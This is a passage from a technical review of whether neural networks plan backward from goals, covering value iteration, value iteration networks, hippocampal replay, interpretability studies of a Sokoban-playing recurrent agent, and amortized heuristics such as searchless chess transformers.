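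The errors about B and H are only possibilities so far. A single-answer probe would misreport the mixtures in the two-layer networks, but none of these studies identifies a published claim of regression or backtracking that rests on such a mistake. Late selection has firmer support as a mechanism, because Zhu and colleagues saw signals for both terms of the score grow quickly once they began training a network to give final answers. They did not test whether networks select intermediate nodes the same way.

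## Value spreading outward from the goal

In the continuous thoughts that Zhu and colleagues studied, each node's weight reflected the progress of the search. A network could instead give each node a number that measures how good it is to be there. These numbers can spread backward from a goal, one step at a time, without the network setting any subgoals.

### The Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards instead of correct answers. Its standard model of a task has states, actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the action leads to state s′. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it always acts as well as possible. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount γ between 0 and 1.

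These values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

A value backup uses the equation as an update rule. It computes the right-hand side from the current estimates for the states that can follow s, and stores the result as the new estimate for s. Value iteration begins with arbitrary estimates, usually zero, and backs up every state in repeated sweeps until the estimates stop changing. The agent then takes the action that gives the largest value in the brackets.

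On the nine-node graph, let entering G earn a reward of 1 and every other move earn nothing, with γ = 0.9. If each sweep uses only the numbers from the sweep before, the values develop like this:

| Sweep | C | B | H | A | S | D, E, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0 |

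The agent at S compares A, worth 0.81, with D, worth 0, and moves to A.

The sweeps reach C first, then B and H, then A, then S. A backward search from G reaches the nodes in the same layers, so a probe for already marked nodes would give the same readings for both methods. Reading the exact values wouldn't distinguish the methods either. A node d steps from G has the value 0.9^(d−1), so its value and its distance from G carry the same information here.

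The layers depend on updating all the nodes at once. A program that updated C, B, A and S in that order, always using the newest numbers, would finish in one sweep. Networks that update many positions in parallel are more likely to show the layered pattern.

### Numbers without subgoals

Regression from "at C" produces two alternative conditions, "at B" and "at H", and the search has to choose which to pursue. Value iteration gives both nodes 0.9 without choosing between them. The maximum in the Bellman equation is taken over the ways out of a node, so it compares A with D at S but never compares B with H as ways into C.

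One could object that backward search on an explicit graph is already dynamic programming, since it builds longer paths from shorter ones. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest paths from a source by repeatedly updating each node's distance,

d_u ← min( d_u, min_v (d_v + w_vu) )

where v runs over the nodes with an edge to u, and w_vu is the length of that edge. With G as the source, the arrows reversed and every edge of length 1, each node's distance is the number of its layer in the backward search. Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, use this algorithm as a standard example of dynamic programming. Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, likewise treats shortest-path problems under exact dynamic programming.

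The objection is correct for problems like this one, where there is little point in asking which of the two methods a network uses. The methods differ when goals are partial descriptions, rewards vary or outcomes are uncertain.

In the blocks world, the goal "red on green and green on blue" describes part of a state. Basic value iteration needs a value for every complete arrangement, and there are 13 arrangements with three blocks and about 59 million with ten. Regression can start from the same two facts however many other blocks there are, and each goal set it produces covers many arrangements.

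Suppose entering F earns a reward of 0.95. F is one step closer to S than G is, so going through D is now worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77 at S, more than the 0.729 available through A. Value iteration therefore switches the first move to D. Regression from G still returns the path through A because it doesn't account for the second reward.

Without that reward, if the move from A reaches B with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends at D, A's value falls to 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.648, but moving to A is still the best choice from S. Strict regression accepts only conditions that guarantee success. Being at A no longer guarantees reaching B, so the search cannot use "at A" as a subgoal and finds no plan from S.

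### Value iteration inside a network

A network can carry out these sweeps if its designers give it suitable layers. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built one for grid maps with obstacles. It works as follows:

1. A small convolutional network turns a picture of the map into a reward map, with one number per square.
2. A further convolution computes a number for every action at every square, using the rewards and current values in the surrounding three-by-three patch.
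3. Each square keeps the largest of its action numbers as its new value.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 K times with the same weights.
5. It reads the action numbers at the agent's own square, and a final layer turns them into a move.

Steps 2 and 3 compute

Q_a(s) = Σ_δ [ W^R_aδ R(s + δ) + W^V_aδ V(s + δ) ]

V(s) = max_a Q_a(s)

where δ runs over the nine positions in the patch. The trained weights W take the place of the discounted transition probabilities. Value moves one square per round, so Tamar and colleagues increased K with the size of the map. In one set of experiments, they used 10 rounds for 8 × 8 maps and 20 for 16 × 16 maps.

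In the main experiments, the network learned only by copying the best moves, without being shown any correct values. On new 28 × 28 maps it reached the goal 97% of the time, compared with 74.2% for an ordinary convolutional network and 76.6% for one whose first layer spanned the whole map. On a sample map, the learned rewards were high at the goal and very low at obstacles, and the values rose around the obstacles to a peak at the goal. Giving each round its own weights, instead of sharing them between rounds, lowered success on 16 × 16 maps from 99.3% to 95.6%.

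These results show that training can fill in the details of value iteration. But the designers built the loop and the maximum into the network, so the experiment is little evidence that a network without those parts would learn the same method.

Even with this design, the network does not match value iteration exactly. The weights are the same at every square, so they cannot represent that a wall blocks one particular move. The network has to discourage such moves by giving walls a low reward. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) found this limitation harmful in its experiments, where value iteration networks often got stuck at false peaks of value and stopped moving.

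### Graph networks as dynamic programmers

Value iteration does not need a grid. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) describes it as a graph network in which the nodes are the agent's possible positions and the edges are its possible moves. In such a network, each node u has a vector x_u, and a layer computes

h_u = φ( x_u, ⊕_v ψ(x_u, x_v) )

Here ψ computes a message from each neighbor v, ⊕ combines the messages by an operation such as a sum or maximum, and φ uses the result to update the node.

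Dudzik and Veličković compare this with the steps of dynamic programming, which they call expand, score and recombine. In Bellman–Ford, expanding a node means finding its neighbors, scoring means adding an edge's length to a neighbor's distance, and recombining means taking the minimum. Earlier researchers argued that a network needs fewer examples to learn an algorithm when its parts match the algorithm's subroutines, but they demonstrated the link between graph networks and dynamic programming only for Bellman–Ford.

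The general case is harder because neural networks multiply and add real numbers, while a shortest-path algorithm adds distances and takes minimums. Dudzik and Veličković therefore define a single operation, the integral transform, that can use different number systems. Depending on the system chosen, it can describe message passing in a graph network or Bellman–Ford.

This correspondence helps a designer choose a network for a task, but it does not show which algorithm a particular trained network uses or in which direction that algorithm runs. Messages can spread from S just as well as from G.

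### Value-like signals in trained networks

The evidence is mixed for networks without built-in value iteration. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer to choose moves in unfamiliar environments. Its input was a record of exploratory moves and any rewards, followed by the agent's current state.

In a five-by-five grid, Fang and Rajan could read the current state's value accurately with a linear probe. The probe did better when they defined value by straight-line distance to the goal instead of by the available moves. They concluded that the network represents the layout of the grid, computes the angle to the goal and moves in that direction, which does not require spreading value from square to square.

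In their tree mazes, by contrast, value was readable only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent across the maze. But the activations for each remembered move also marked whether it lay on the path between the root and the reward. The last layer's decisions got worse when the researchers limited its attention to moves not marked as on the path, but its output was unaffected when they limited its attention to on-path moves involving the current state.

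The marks became readable first for moves near the reward and far from it, and later for those in between. Fang and Rajan suggest that the network links moves backward from the reward and marks them as it goes. The marks far from the reward may have become readable early simply because the root is only six steps from the reward, so any state further away cannot be on the path. The intervention shows that the network uses the marks, but the evidence that they spread outward from the reward comes from probes and attention patterns.

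A maze solver may also reach the answer without using distances from the goal. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) compared a recurrent network with dead-end filling, which repeatedly closes squares that have only one exit until the solution remains. Their outputs largely agreed for mazes whose start was a dead end. When a maze had loops, the network left them in its answer, as dead-end filling does. If we ignore the direction of the arrows in the nine-node graph, dead-end filling would remove F and H, then E, then D, leaving the path from S to G.

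In a maze with loops, distances help a solver choose the shorter route. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes a system called CRAM that solves problems by letting its activations settle. On mazes with a single solution, it fills dead ends. On 30 × 30 mazes with loops, it solved none until the researchers added a layer that could store distances, and then it solved 99.9%. A cell at distance d from the goal first became nonzero in this layer after d + 1 updates. This is a clear case of a value-like signal spreading at run time, though the layer's design partly explains the spread.

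*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), a speculative theoretical paper, connects the graded signal with the search front. In its equations, a signal carried back from the goal becomes a sharp front at high gain and reaches each cell at a time equal to that cell's distance from the goal. The same mechanism could therefore resemble backward breadth-first search at high gain and value iteration at lower gain.

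How quickly a solver's answers improve may reveal little about its method. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a recurrent network on 300 mazes. The answers contained a valid path in 24.7% of cases at first, 88.7% after one recurrent update and about 93% later. Long paths should have taken many updates if value advanced one cell per update. But the jump doesn't rule out value spreading within a single update, which may contain several steps of computation.

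A network can also represent value without using it much. *Represented but Not Used* (Aghzal, 2026) found that linear probes could read the values of actions from language-model agents even when the agents chose worse actions. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction had only a limited effect on the agents' choices. Changes that followed how hidden states naturally vary with value had more effect, and improved the agents' decisions in both environments tested. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares certain activations in the Sokoban agent to a value function. These activations do affect the agent's moves, but they do not include a discount or the penalty for each step.

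### Value that spreads during training

A network that represents useful values may have computed none of them at run time. Temporal-difference learning moves value backward during training, after each step the agent takes:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose an agent repeatedly walks from S through A, B and C to G, all values start at zero, and α is 1. The first walk changes only C's value, because B was updated a step earlier, when C's value was still zero. The second walk raises B to 0.9, the third raises A to 0.81, and the fourth raises S to 0.729.

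Values spread in the same order as in value iteration, but over four walks. Afterward, the agent can look up 0.729 for S without computing anything for C or B. When a network stores the values, training changes its weights, and a forward pass then maps a state directly to its value.

*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses a network with two hidden layers that takes only four numbers, the coordinates of the agent and the goal, and outputs one value. Because the input contains no map, the network cannot spread value across one during a forward pass. The agent evaluates each state it could move to next and usually moves to the best one.

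A trained value function can also reflect an action's preconditions. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) edited what an agent observed in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and recorded how its estimated value changed. The estimates reflected, among other things, the rules for when a diamond can be collected. This shows that the network learned about the preconditions during training, but it doesn't show that the network derives them as subgoals while it plays.

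Values learned this way can form the same kind of map as those in a value iteration network. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) plotted learned values for simulated robots in large mazes. The values fell with distance from the goal, measured along the maze. On a scale where the goal scores 0 and a state that never reaches it scores −1, cells 20 steps from the goal already scored −0.91 in one experiment, and the start was 10 cells further away. Changing the training settings let the goal affect values at greater distances. A researcher who found only the finished map inside an agent could not tell from its shape whether the value had spread during training or at run time.

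The doubling seen in path merging also has a counterpart in training. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares n-step backups with a method that repeatedly joins shorter segments. For a route of 1,024 steps, eight-step backups need roughly 128 successive stages, while joining segments needs about 10.

Readers cannot tell from the name of a learning rule when the computation happens. *One for All* (2026) proves that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out one temporal-difference update per layer, using example transitions in the input. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) constructs a transformer that runs a related update, and *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) does so for a soft version of the maximum in value iteration. In these constructions, value can move backward at run time while the weights stay fixed. They show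 what a transformer can compute, but finding out whether an ordinary trained agent does the same requires evidence from its activations.

### Reverse replay in the brain

Neuroscientists face a similar ambiguity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Some of its neurons fire when an animal is in a particular place. When the animal pauses, these neurons can fire in rapid sequences that retrace a route, which researchers call replay. According to *What is memory?*, the sequence tends to run forward before a journey on a familiar maze and backward at its end.

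Mattar and Daw proposed in 2018 that each replayed step is a Bellman backup, even though backward replay looks like a search from the goal. In their account, which *Exploring replay* sets out, the brain favors the backups that would most improve future reward. A backup's priority is the product of gain and need. Gain measures how much the backup would improve the animal's choices at a state, and need measures how much the animal can expect to visit that state.

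A rat has just found food at G for the first time, in a maze where it could also turn back at any point. Backing up B would achieve nothing yet, because C still has no value. Backing up C is useful, and once that is done, so is backing up B, then A, then S. The best order is therefore backward, even though the rat has set no subgoals. Before the next run, the need term gives more weight to places just ahead, so forward sequences are more likely.

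The order of replay does not even prove that the brain is updating values. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* describes a model that selects replays based on the animal's past experience and the layout of its surroundings, without calculating what an update would achieve. The sequences it produces are often optimal by Mattar and Daw's criterion, especially early in learning. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* also reproduces existing findings, using a memory model that does not optimize behavior.

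Experimental results are also mixed. In four rats, *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* found no preference for forward or backward replay. Most replay occurred between trials at the main reward site, and the researchers concluded that it was unlikely to support route planning. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that, before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After feedback, they replayed more of the paths they had visited less often recently, which suggests that this later replay helps to preserve memories.

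## The Sokoban agent described as bidirectional search

It is also disputed whether the backward activity in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban is a search from the goal or a spread of value. Researchers have called the network's method bidirectional search. They have studied its weights as well as its activations, so each part of that description can be checked.

### An agent that plays better with time to think

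A Sokoban player can push a box but never pull it, so one wrong push, for instance into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on randomly generated levels with four boxes and four targets. The training was model-free, meaning the agent learned from rewards alone and had no built-in component for simulating moves.

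They called the agent's network a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It combines convolution with recurrence and carries its hidden state from one move to the next. The version that later researchers studied most, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, in rounds called ticks. If i_t is the encoded picture of the board at step t, and f is one run through the three layers, the new hidden state is

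s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Most information travels one square per layer, though a pooling step also sends a summary of each layer to the whole board. The design has no search tree and no value iteration loop.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior rather than mechanism. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time. After a billion training steps, their DRC agent solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 96% for a large convolutional network without recurrence. A value iteration network adapted for Sokoban solved only 56%, although it nearly matched the DRC agent at finding routes on simple maps.

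Researchers give the agent extra computation by showing it the starting position several times before letting it move. In a later copy of the agent, six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%, so the agent does something useful at run time besides looking up stored answers. But forward search, spreading values and repeated correction of a rough guess would all benefit from extra steps, so the improvement does not show which algorithm the agent uses.

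### Plans that grow from both ends

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) agent and probed its activations square by square. One probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off a given square, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe's input was only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, yet it did far better than a probe given the board itself. Adding activations from the surrounding three-by-three patch barely helped, so the network seems to store each part of its plan at the corresponding square.

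When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, they usually saw connected routes from boxes to targets. They then followed such routes tick by tick on levels they had designed to make the plans easy to see. Some routes grew forward from boxes and others backward from targets, often several at once, until they joined.

The network also changed some routes. In one level, it first marked a short route down a corridor, but pushing the box that way would have blocked the player's path. A few ticks later, it had replaced this with a longer route. In other levels, it first routed two boxes to the same target, then switched one to a different target. The network also connected boxes to targets when the researchers removed the player from the level, although in some cases the plan later disappeared.

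Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent's method strongly resembles parallelized bidirectional search, and described this part of their analysis as qualitative. The arrows show the plan at each tick, but not the process that produced it. Values spreading from both ends could produce similar arrows.

They had stronger evidence that the agent uses the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, 200 for the player's path and 200 for a box's path, and edited the activations g at selected squares:

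g′ = g + w_k

Here w_k is the probe's weight vector for class k. The intervention added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | With random vectors | Box takes the long route | With random vectors |
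|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with random vectors varied widely between runs, but the difference was large in the third layer for both kinds of route. The agent therefore acts on the plan that the probes decode, regardless of how the network forms it.

### A plan without clear signs of search

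*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes plans from search, a distinction that the word "planning" tends to hide. It defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best, so an agent can have a plan without searching for it.

They found good evidence of a plan in their own DRC(3,3) agent, even on hard levels. A probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations to redirect a box worked in 49.3% of cases on average. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. This measure allows for the agent's resistance to pushes that would ruin the level.

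The agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, although every step carries a small penalty. It apparently learned to do this during training because circling gives the network more time to extend its plan. The plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during these circles, compared with 1.37 at similar moments in other games. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles.

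The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search explicitly. They could not find a probe for the value of a plan, and they saw no sign that the agent held several plans at once. The amount of thinking time that helped on a level also did not track the number of nodes expanded by A*. A* is a standard search algorithm that always expands the node with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining.

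These negative results are weak evidence against search, since a linear probe can miss what a network represents nonlinearly. The comparison with A* also assumes that a search expands one node at a time. A network that updates every square at once may need no more rounds for a level with many dead ends than for a level with few.

### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the same network and examined its weights in *Interpreting learned search*, also issued as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The weights stay the same on every level, so they can reveal a general mechanism, whereas a series of pictures shows only examples.

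Each of the agent's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so there are 96 channels in total. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected each channel and identified 59 path channels, which record where boxes and the player will go. A box-right channel, for instance, is active at every square from which the agent will push a box to the right. Twenty of the path channels follow boxes, ten follow the player and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 channels include some for the next move, some for the positions of targets, and 21 that the researchers could not label.

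Some path channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others hold moves up to 50 steps away. The long-term channels are needed when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. If the first box will go right and the second down, the second box's downward move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then transfers to a short-term one.

To find out where the network keeps its plan between moves, the researchers erased the older memory in one group of channels at a time. They replaced the group's activations with those the network computes from the previous observation alone, starting with a blank hidden state. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6% for the path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Group size explains only part of the difference, because the same treatment of 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the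 share by 41.3%. The plan therefore sits mainly in the path channels, though the others also contribute.

### How a path grows

The agent builds plans using kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolution applies around each square. The kernels that take the board as input first mark squares ahead of a box or the player in the direction of travel, and squares leading up to a target. Other kernels then extend these marks in both directions.

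If we ignore the gates of the recurrent layers, the input to a box-right channel at square x of a row has roughly this form:

input to R(x) = a R(x − 1) + b R(x + 1) + turns + start marks − stops − c [U(x) + D(x) + L(x)]

R, U, D and L are the activations for pushes right, up, down and left, and a, b and c are positive weights. The term with a extends a path forward. A box pushed right from x − 1 lands on x, where the agent can push it right again. The term with b extends a path backward. If the plan is to push a box right from x + 1, a push right from x would bring the box there.

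Suppose a corridor has squares numbered 1 to 7, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7. The agent must push right from squares 1 to 6. If each end starts with a single mark, the plan develops like this:

| Round | Marked from the box | Marked from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |

The two halves of the plan now join. A probe would find the first and last pushes at the same time, and the pushes between them later.

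The "turns" in the formula come from kernels that pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so that a push right can follow a push down. These kernels are weaker than the ones that extend a path straight ahead, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them. The "stops" are negative signals that keep a path from running past a target or into an obstacle.

Once a box has a route, the player's channels copy it, shifted by one square because the player stands behind the box. They also find a path for the player to reach the box. Other channels pick out the next move from this combined plan, and editing these channels made the agent take the intended action in about 99% of cases.

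### Pruning and choosing

Extension in both directions also lets the network abandon a bad path. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this on a 20 × 20 level. The backward path from the target reached a junction where the box could arrive from above or from the left. Straight extension is stronger, so the path continued upward, hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall.

The network produces strong negative activations at walls. This negative signal spread from the dead end back along the path to the junction and weakened the route from above. The route from the left then strengthened and grew until it met the path coming from the box.

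To test this explanation, the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive. The dead-end path remained, and the plan went straight through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when a square in the plan was next to a square with negative activation and had lost more than half its own activation. Forcing the negative square to be positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones, where negative activations have other uses.

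This partly answers the worry that a change in the relative strengths of two subgoals could be mistaken for backtracking. Here the change depends on the obstacle, because it does not happen when the obstacle's signal is gone. The alternative was already available at the junction and grew stronger when the competing option weakened, whereas a classical planner would return to a saved list of untried branches.

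The last term of the formula makes the directions compete. At each square, the short-term channel for one direction suppresses those for the others, so a slightly stronger direction soon eliminates the rest. The researchers call this winner-takes-all. On a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other right, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. So two candidate routes can coexist, contrary to what the 2024 study had suggested, until this competition eliminates one.

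### Other training runs and larger boards

The evidence for this account comes from more than one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights and found that all four had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend paths in both directions. Most also showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. An automatic method labeled the channels in these networks, and its labels for the original network agreed only moderately well with the manual ones.

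The researchers also used their explanation to fix a failure on larger boards. The part of the network that picks the final move fits only 10 × 10 boards, so they replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the last layer. With this change, the network solved the level with the dead end at 20 × 20 but failed when they enlarged it to 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. The activations faded as the path grew, so it could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, the path grew further and the network solved the 40 × 40 version.

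This supports the claim that activation spreading through these kernels builds the plan. But the repair was not very specific, since it strengthened many kernels at once, and strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well. It was also fragile. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the same 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed erratically.

### The case for search

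Classical search needs a way to represent situations, a model of what actions do, a rule for what to explore next and a way to choose among the results. Taufeeque and colleagues find a counterpart to each in the Sokoban agent's network. The extension kernels are the most convincing counterpart, because they encode how a push moves a box and work in both directions. The network also generates alternatives, discards those that hit obstacles and acts on the one that remains.

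The 2025 analysis fills the main gaps that cast doubt, in the 2024 study, on whether the agent searches. The earlier failure to find a probe for value is also less surprising if the network never scores each plan separately and a path's survival depends on the strength of its own activations.

But the kernels capture only part of what a push requires. To push a box from x to x + 1, the agent needs the box at x and the player at x − 1. Regression from "box at x + 1" should produce both conditions, but the backward kernel produces only the first. Other channels represent the player's position, and how the network links the two conditions is not fully explained. In the levels that Bush and colleagues show, the network drops box routes when the player could not get into position to push, so it must use the second condition somehow. The extension kernels alone cannot account for this.

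The agent also lacks Pohl's stopping test, which rules out a shorter path, and tends to settle on whichever path connects first.

### The case for value propagation

The path channels also look like the action values in a value iteration network. Their values spread along possible routes, and the highest value at a square determines the direction. On this reading, the target supplies good values, the obstacles supply bad ones, and the plan is where the good values end up.

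Value iteration passes information only from later states to earlier ones, whereas in the Sokoban network positive and negative activations travel both ways along a path, so a problem near the box can weaken the activations at squares near the target. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the strength of a plan as an equilibrium resulting from this exchange, rather than a number assigned to it.

The activations also don't reflect the penalty of 0.1 for each step. The researchers showed this on a level with two routes from a box to a target, 13 and 7 squares long, where the network's choice depended on how soon and how strongly each route connected. They set the network's starting state so that all but the last two squares of each route were already marked. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with stronger activation because it ran straight, and the network chose it. When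 they left three squares unmarked on the longer route and two on the shorter, the network chose the shorter one.

In ordinary play the agent usually prefers short routes, because paths grow at a similar pace and short ones connect first. In value iteration, that preference comes instead from comparing discounted or penalized rewards. A discount would have favored the 7-square route, so the fading on large boards is not a discount, though it may look like one.

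The network has an output that estimates future reward, which its training method requires. Taufeeque and colleagues think this output probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network computes this estimate from a finished plan and does not use it to choose between routes.

### The case for neither

A planner that searched Sokoban positions would represent the locations of the player and all four boxes together in a single state. The network has no such state. It works out a route for each box separately, and each layer has its own version of the plan. Two boxes can therefore have routes to the same target for several ticks, even though no sequence of legal moves could carry out both.

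The network updates every square in every round, including squares that turn out not to matter, rather than taking one position at a time from a frontier. Value iteration also updates every state at once, but a state in Sokoban is an arrangement of the whole board, while the network spreads values across individual squares. The difference matters because a box on a given square may be easy to move or permanently stuck, depending on where the other boxes are.

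Some of the agent's behavior is still unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, and the researchers cannot explain when it switches. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The unlabeled channels may explain this behavior, as they seem to matter more on difficult levels.

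Taufeeque and colleagues accept most of these differences but still argue that familiar terms are enough to understand the agent, which they say implements "familiar mechanisms in alien ways". In slides for a later conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use the more guarded phrase "sort of a value function". They also present the agent as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

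"Bidirectional search" fairly describes how the network finds a route for one box, provided the term does not imply a frontier or a guarantee of the shortest path. The term fits less well for solving a whole level, because that also depends on the order in which the boxes are moved and the player's position, and the known mechanisms explain only part of how the network handles either. Calling the activations "values" helps explain how the network chooses one route over another, but it wrongly suggests that they measure expected reward.

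### The senses in which the agent plans backward

There is strong evidence that information flows backward from the goal. Paths start at the targets, the kernels extend them toward the boxes, and changing the activations at a dead end changes the plan further back. Information also flows forward from the boxes.

Pushes near a target often become readable before pushes in the middle of a route, but so do pushes near the box. The order is therefore only partly goal-first, and the agent's next push may be among the first parts of the plan to become readable.

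The evidence that the agent conditions on later moves is less direct. The wall experiment shows that activations further along a possible route affect which route the plan includes. But in the steering experiments, Bush and colleagues edited the start of the long route together with squares along the short one, so the success rates do not show how much the later squares alone affect the first move.

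For a single box, the agent comes closer to regression than the tree-climbing transformer does. The junction in the 20 × 20 level has two ways into the same square, like B and H leading into C in the nine-node graph, and the network tries one and then switches to the other. It derives both from how pushes move boxes, and its moves depend on the result. But regression would carry all of a push's conditions back to the start, including where the player must stand, and nobody has shown that the network does this.

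## Learned heuristics that reproduce the results of backward search

The Sokoban agent works out its routes during play. A network can also make the same moves as a backward search without searching at all, if it has learned a mapping that goes directly from a situation to an answer. Computer scientists call such a mapping an amortized heuristic, because it replaces computation at run time with computation done during training.

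If preparing the mapping costs P and each use of it costs u, then solving n problems costs on average

P/n + u

per problem. A search pays its full price every time, so amortization becomes more attractive the more often similar problems come up.

### Searching once and looking up afterwards

Classical programs amortized backward search long before neural networks did. To build a chess endgame table, a program starts from every possible checkmate with a few pieces left on the board and works backward, recording how many moves each position is from mate. For positions that White can win, the rules are

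d(s) = 1 + min d(s′) if White is to move

d(s) = 1 + max d(s′) if Black is to move

where s′ runs over the positions one move later and checkmate itself has d = 0. White chooses the fastest win and Black the slowest loss. The program can fill in a position with Black to move only when every Black move leads to a position that White wins. Once the table is complete, White can play perfectly by looking up the position after each legal move and choosing the smallest number.

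Joseph Culberson and Jonathan Schaeffer developed pattern databases in the 1990s for the fifteen puzzle, whose sliding numbered tiles have too many arrangements to store. Their program ignored some of the tiles and searched backward from the solved arrangement of the rest, storing the distance to each arrangement it reached. Placing all the tiles takes at least as many moves as placing some of them, so the stored distance is never more than the number of moves needed to solve the full puzzle. A forward search can use the stored distances to decide which arrangements to try first.

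On the nine-node graph, one backward search from G fills in the whole table.

| Node | C | B | H | A | S | D, E, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to G | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | ∞ |

An agent at S looks up 3 for A and infinity for D, and moves to A. It takes no backward step at run time and needs no information about whether C or B lies on the way.

The table is only valid for this goal and these edges. If someone replaces the edge from C to G with one from F to G, the agent will still go to A and get stuck at C, while a program that searches the new graph will go to D. Chess suits amortization because its rules and goal never change, but a table of all its positions would be too large to store. A network trained on solved positions can approximate that table using weights instead of entries. The training answers can come from a search program or from the agent's own games, as in temporal-difference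 learning.

### Chess without explicit search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far this approach can go. They had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in about 530 million positions from 10 million online games. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single process about 8,864 days.

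They then trained transformers to predict the evaluation, which is an estimated chance of winning, from the position and the move. To play, the largest network scores each legal move in a separate forward pass, and the program picks the move with the highest score:

move = argmax_a Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the predicted chance of winning after move a in position s. The program never generates a sequence of future moves.

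In fast online games against people, this player reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. It did much worse against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament in which a 400-point rating lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer, no explicit search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy network, no explicit search | 2292 | 88.6% |
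| Leela with 400 search simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memorized positions cannot explain the puzzle score, because fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The network must have learned something more general, but we can't tell what from its good play. Even the training answers came from Stockfish, which mainly searches forward, whereas endgame tables are built by searching backward.

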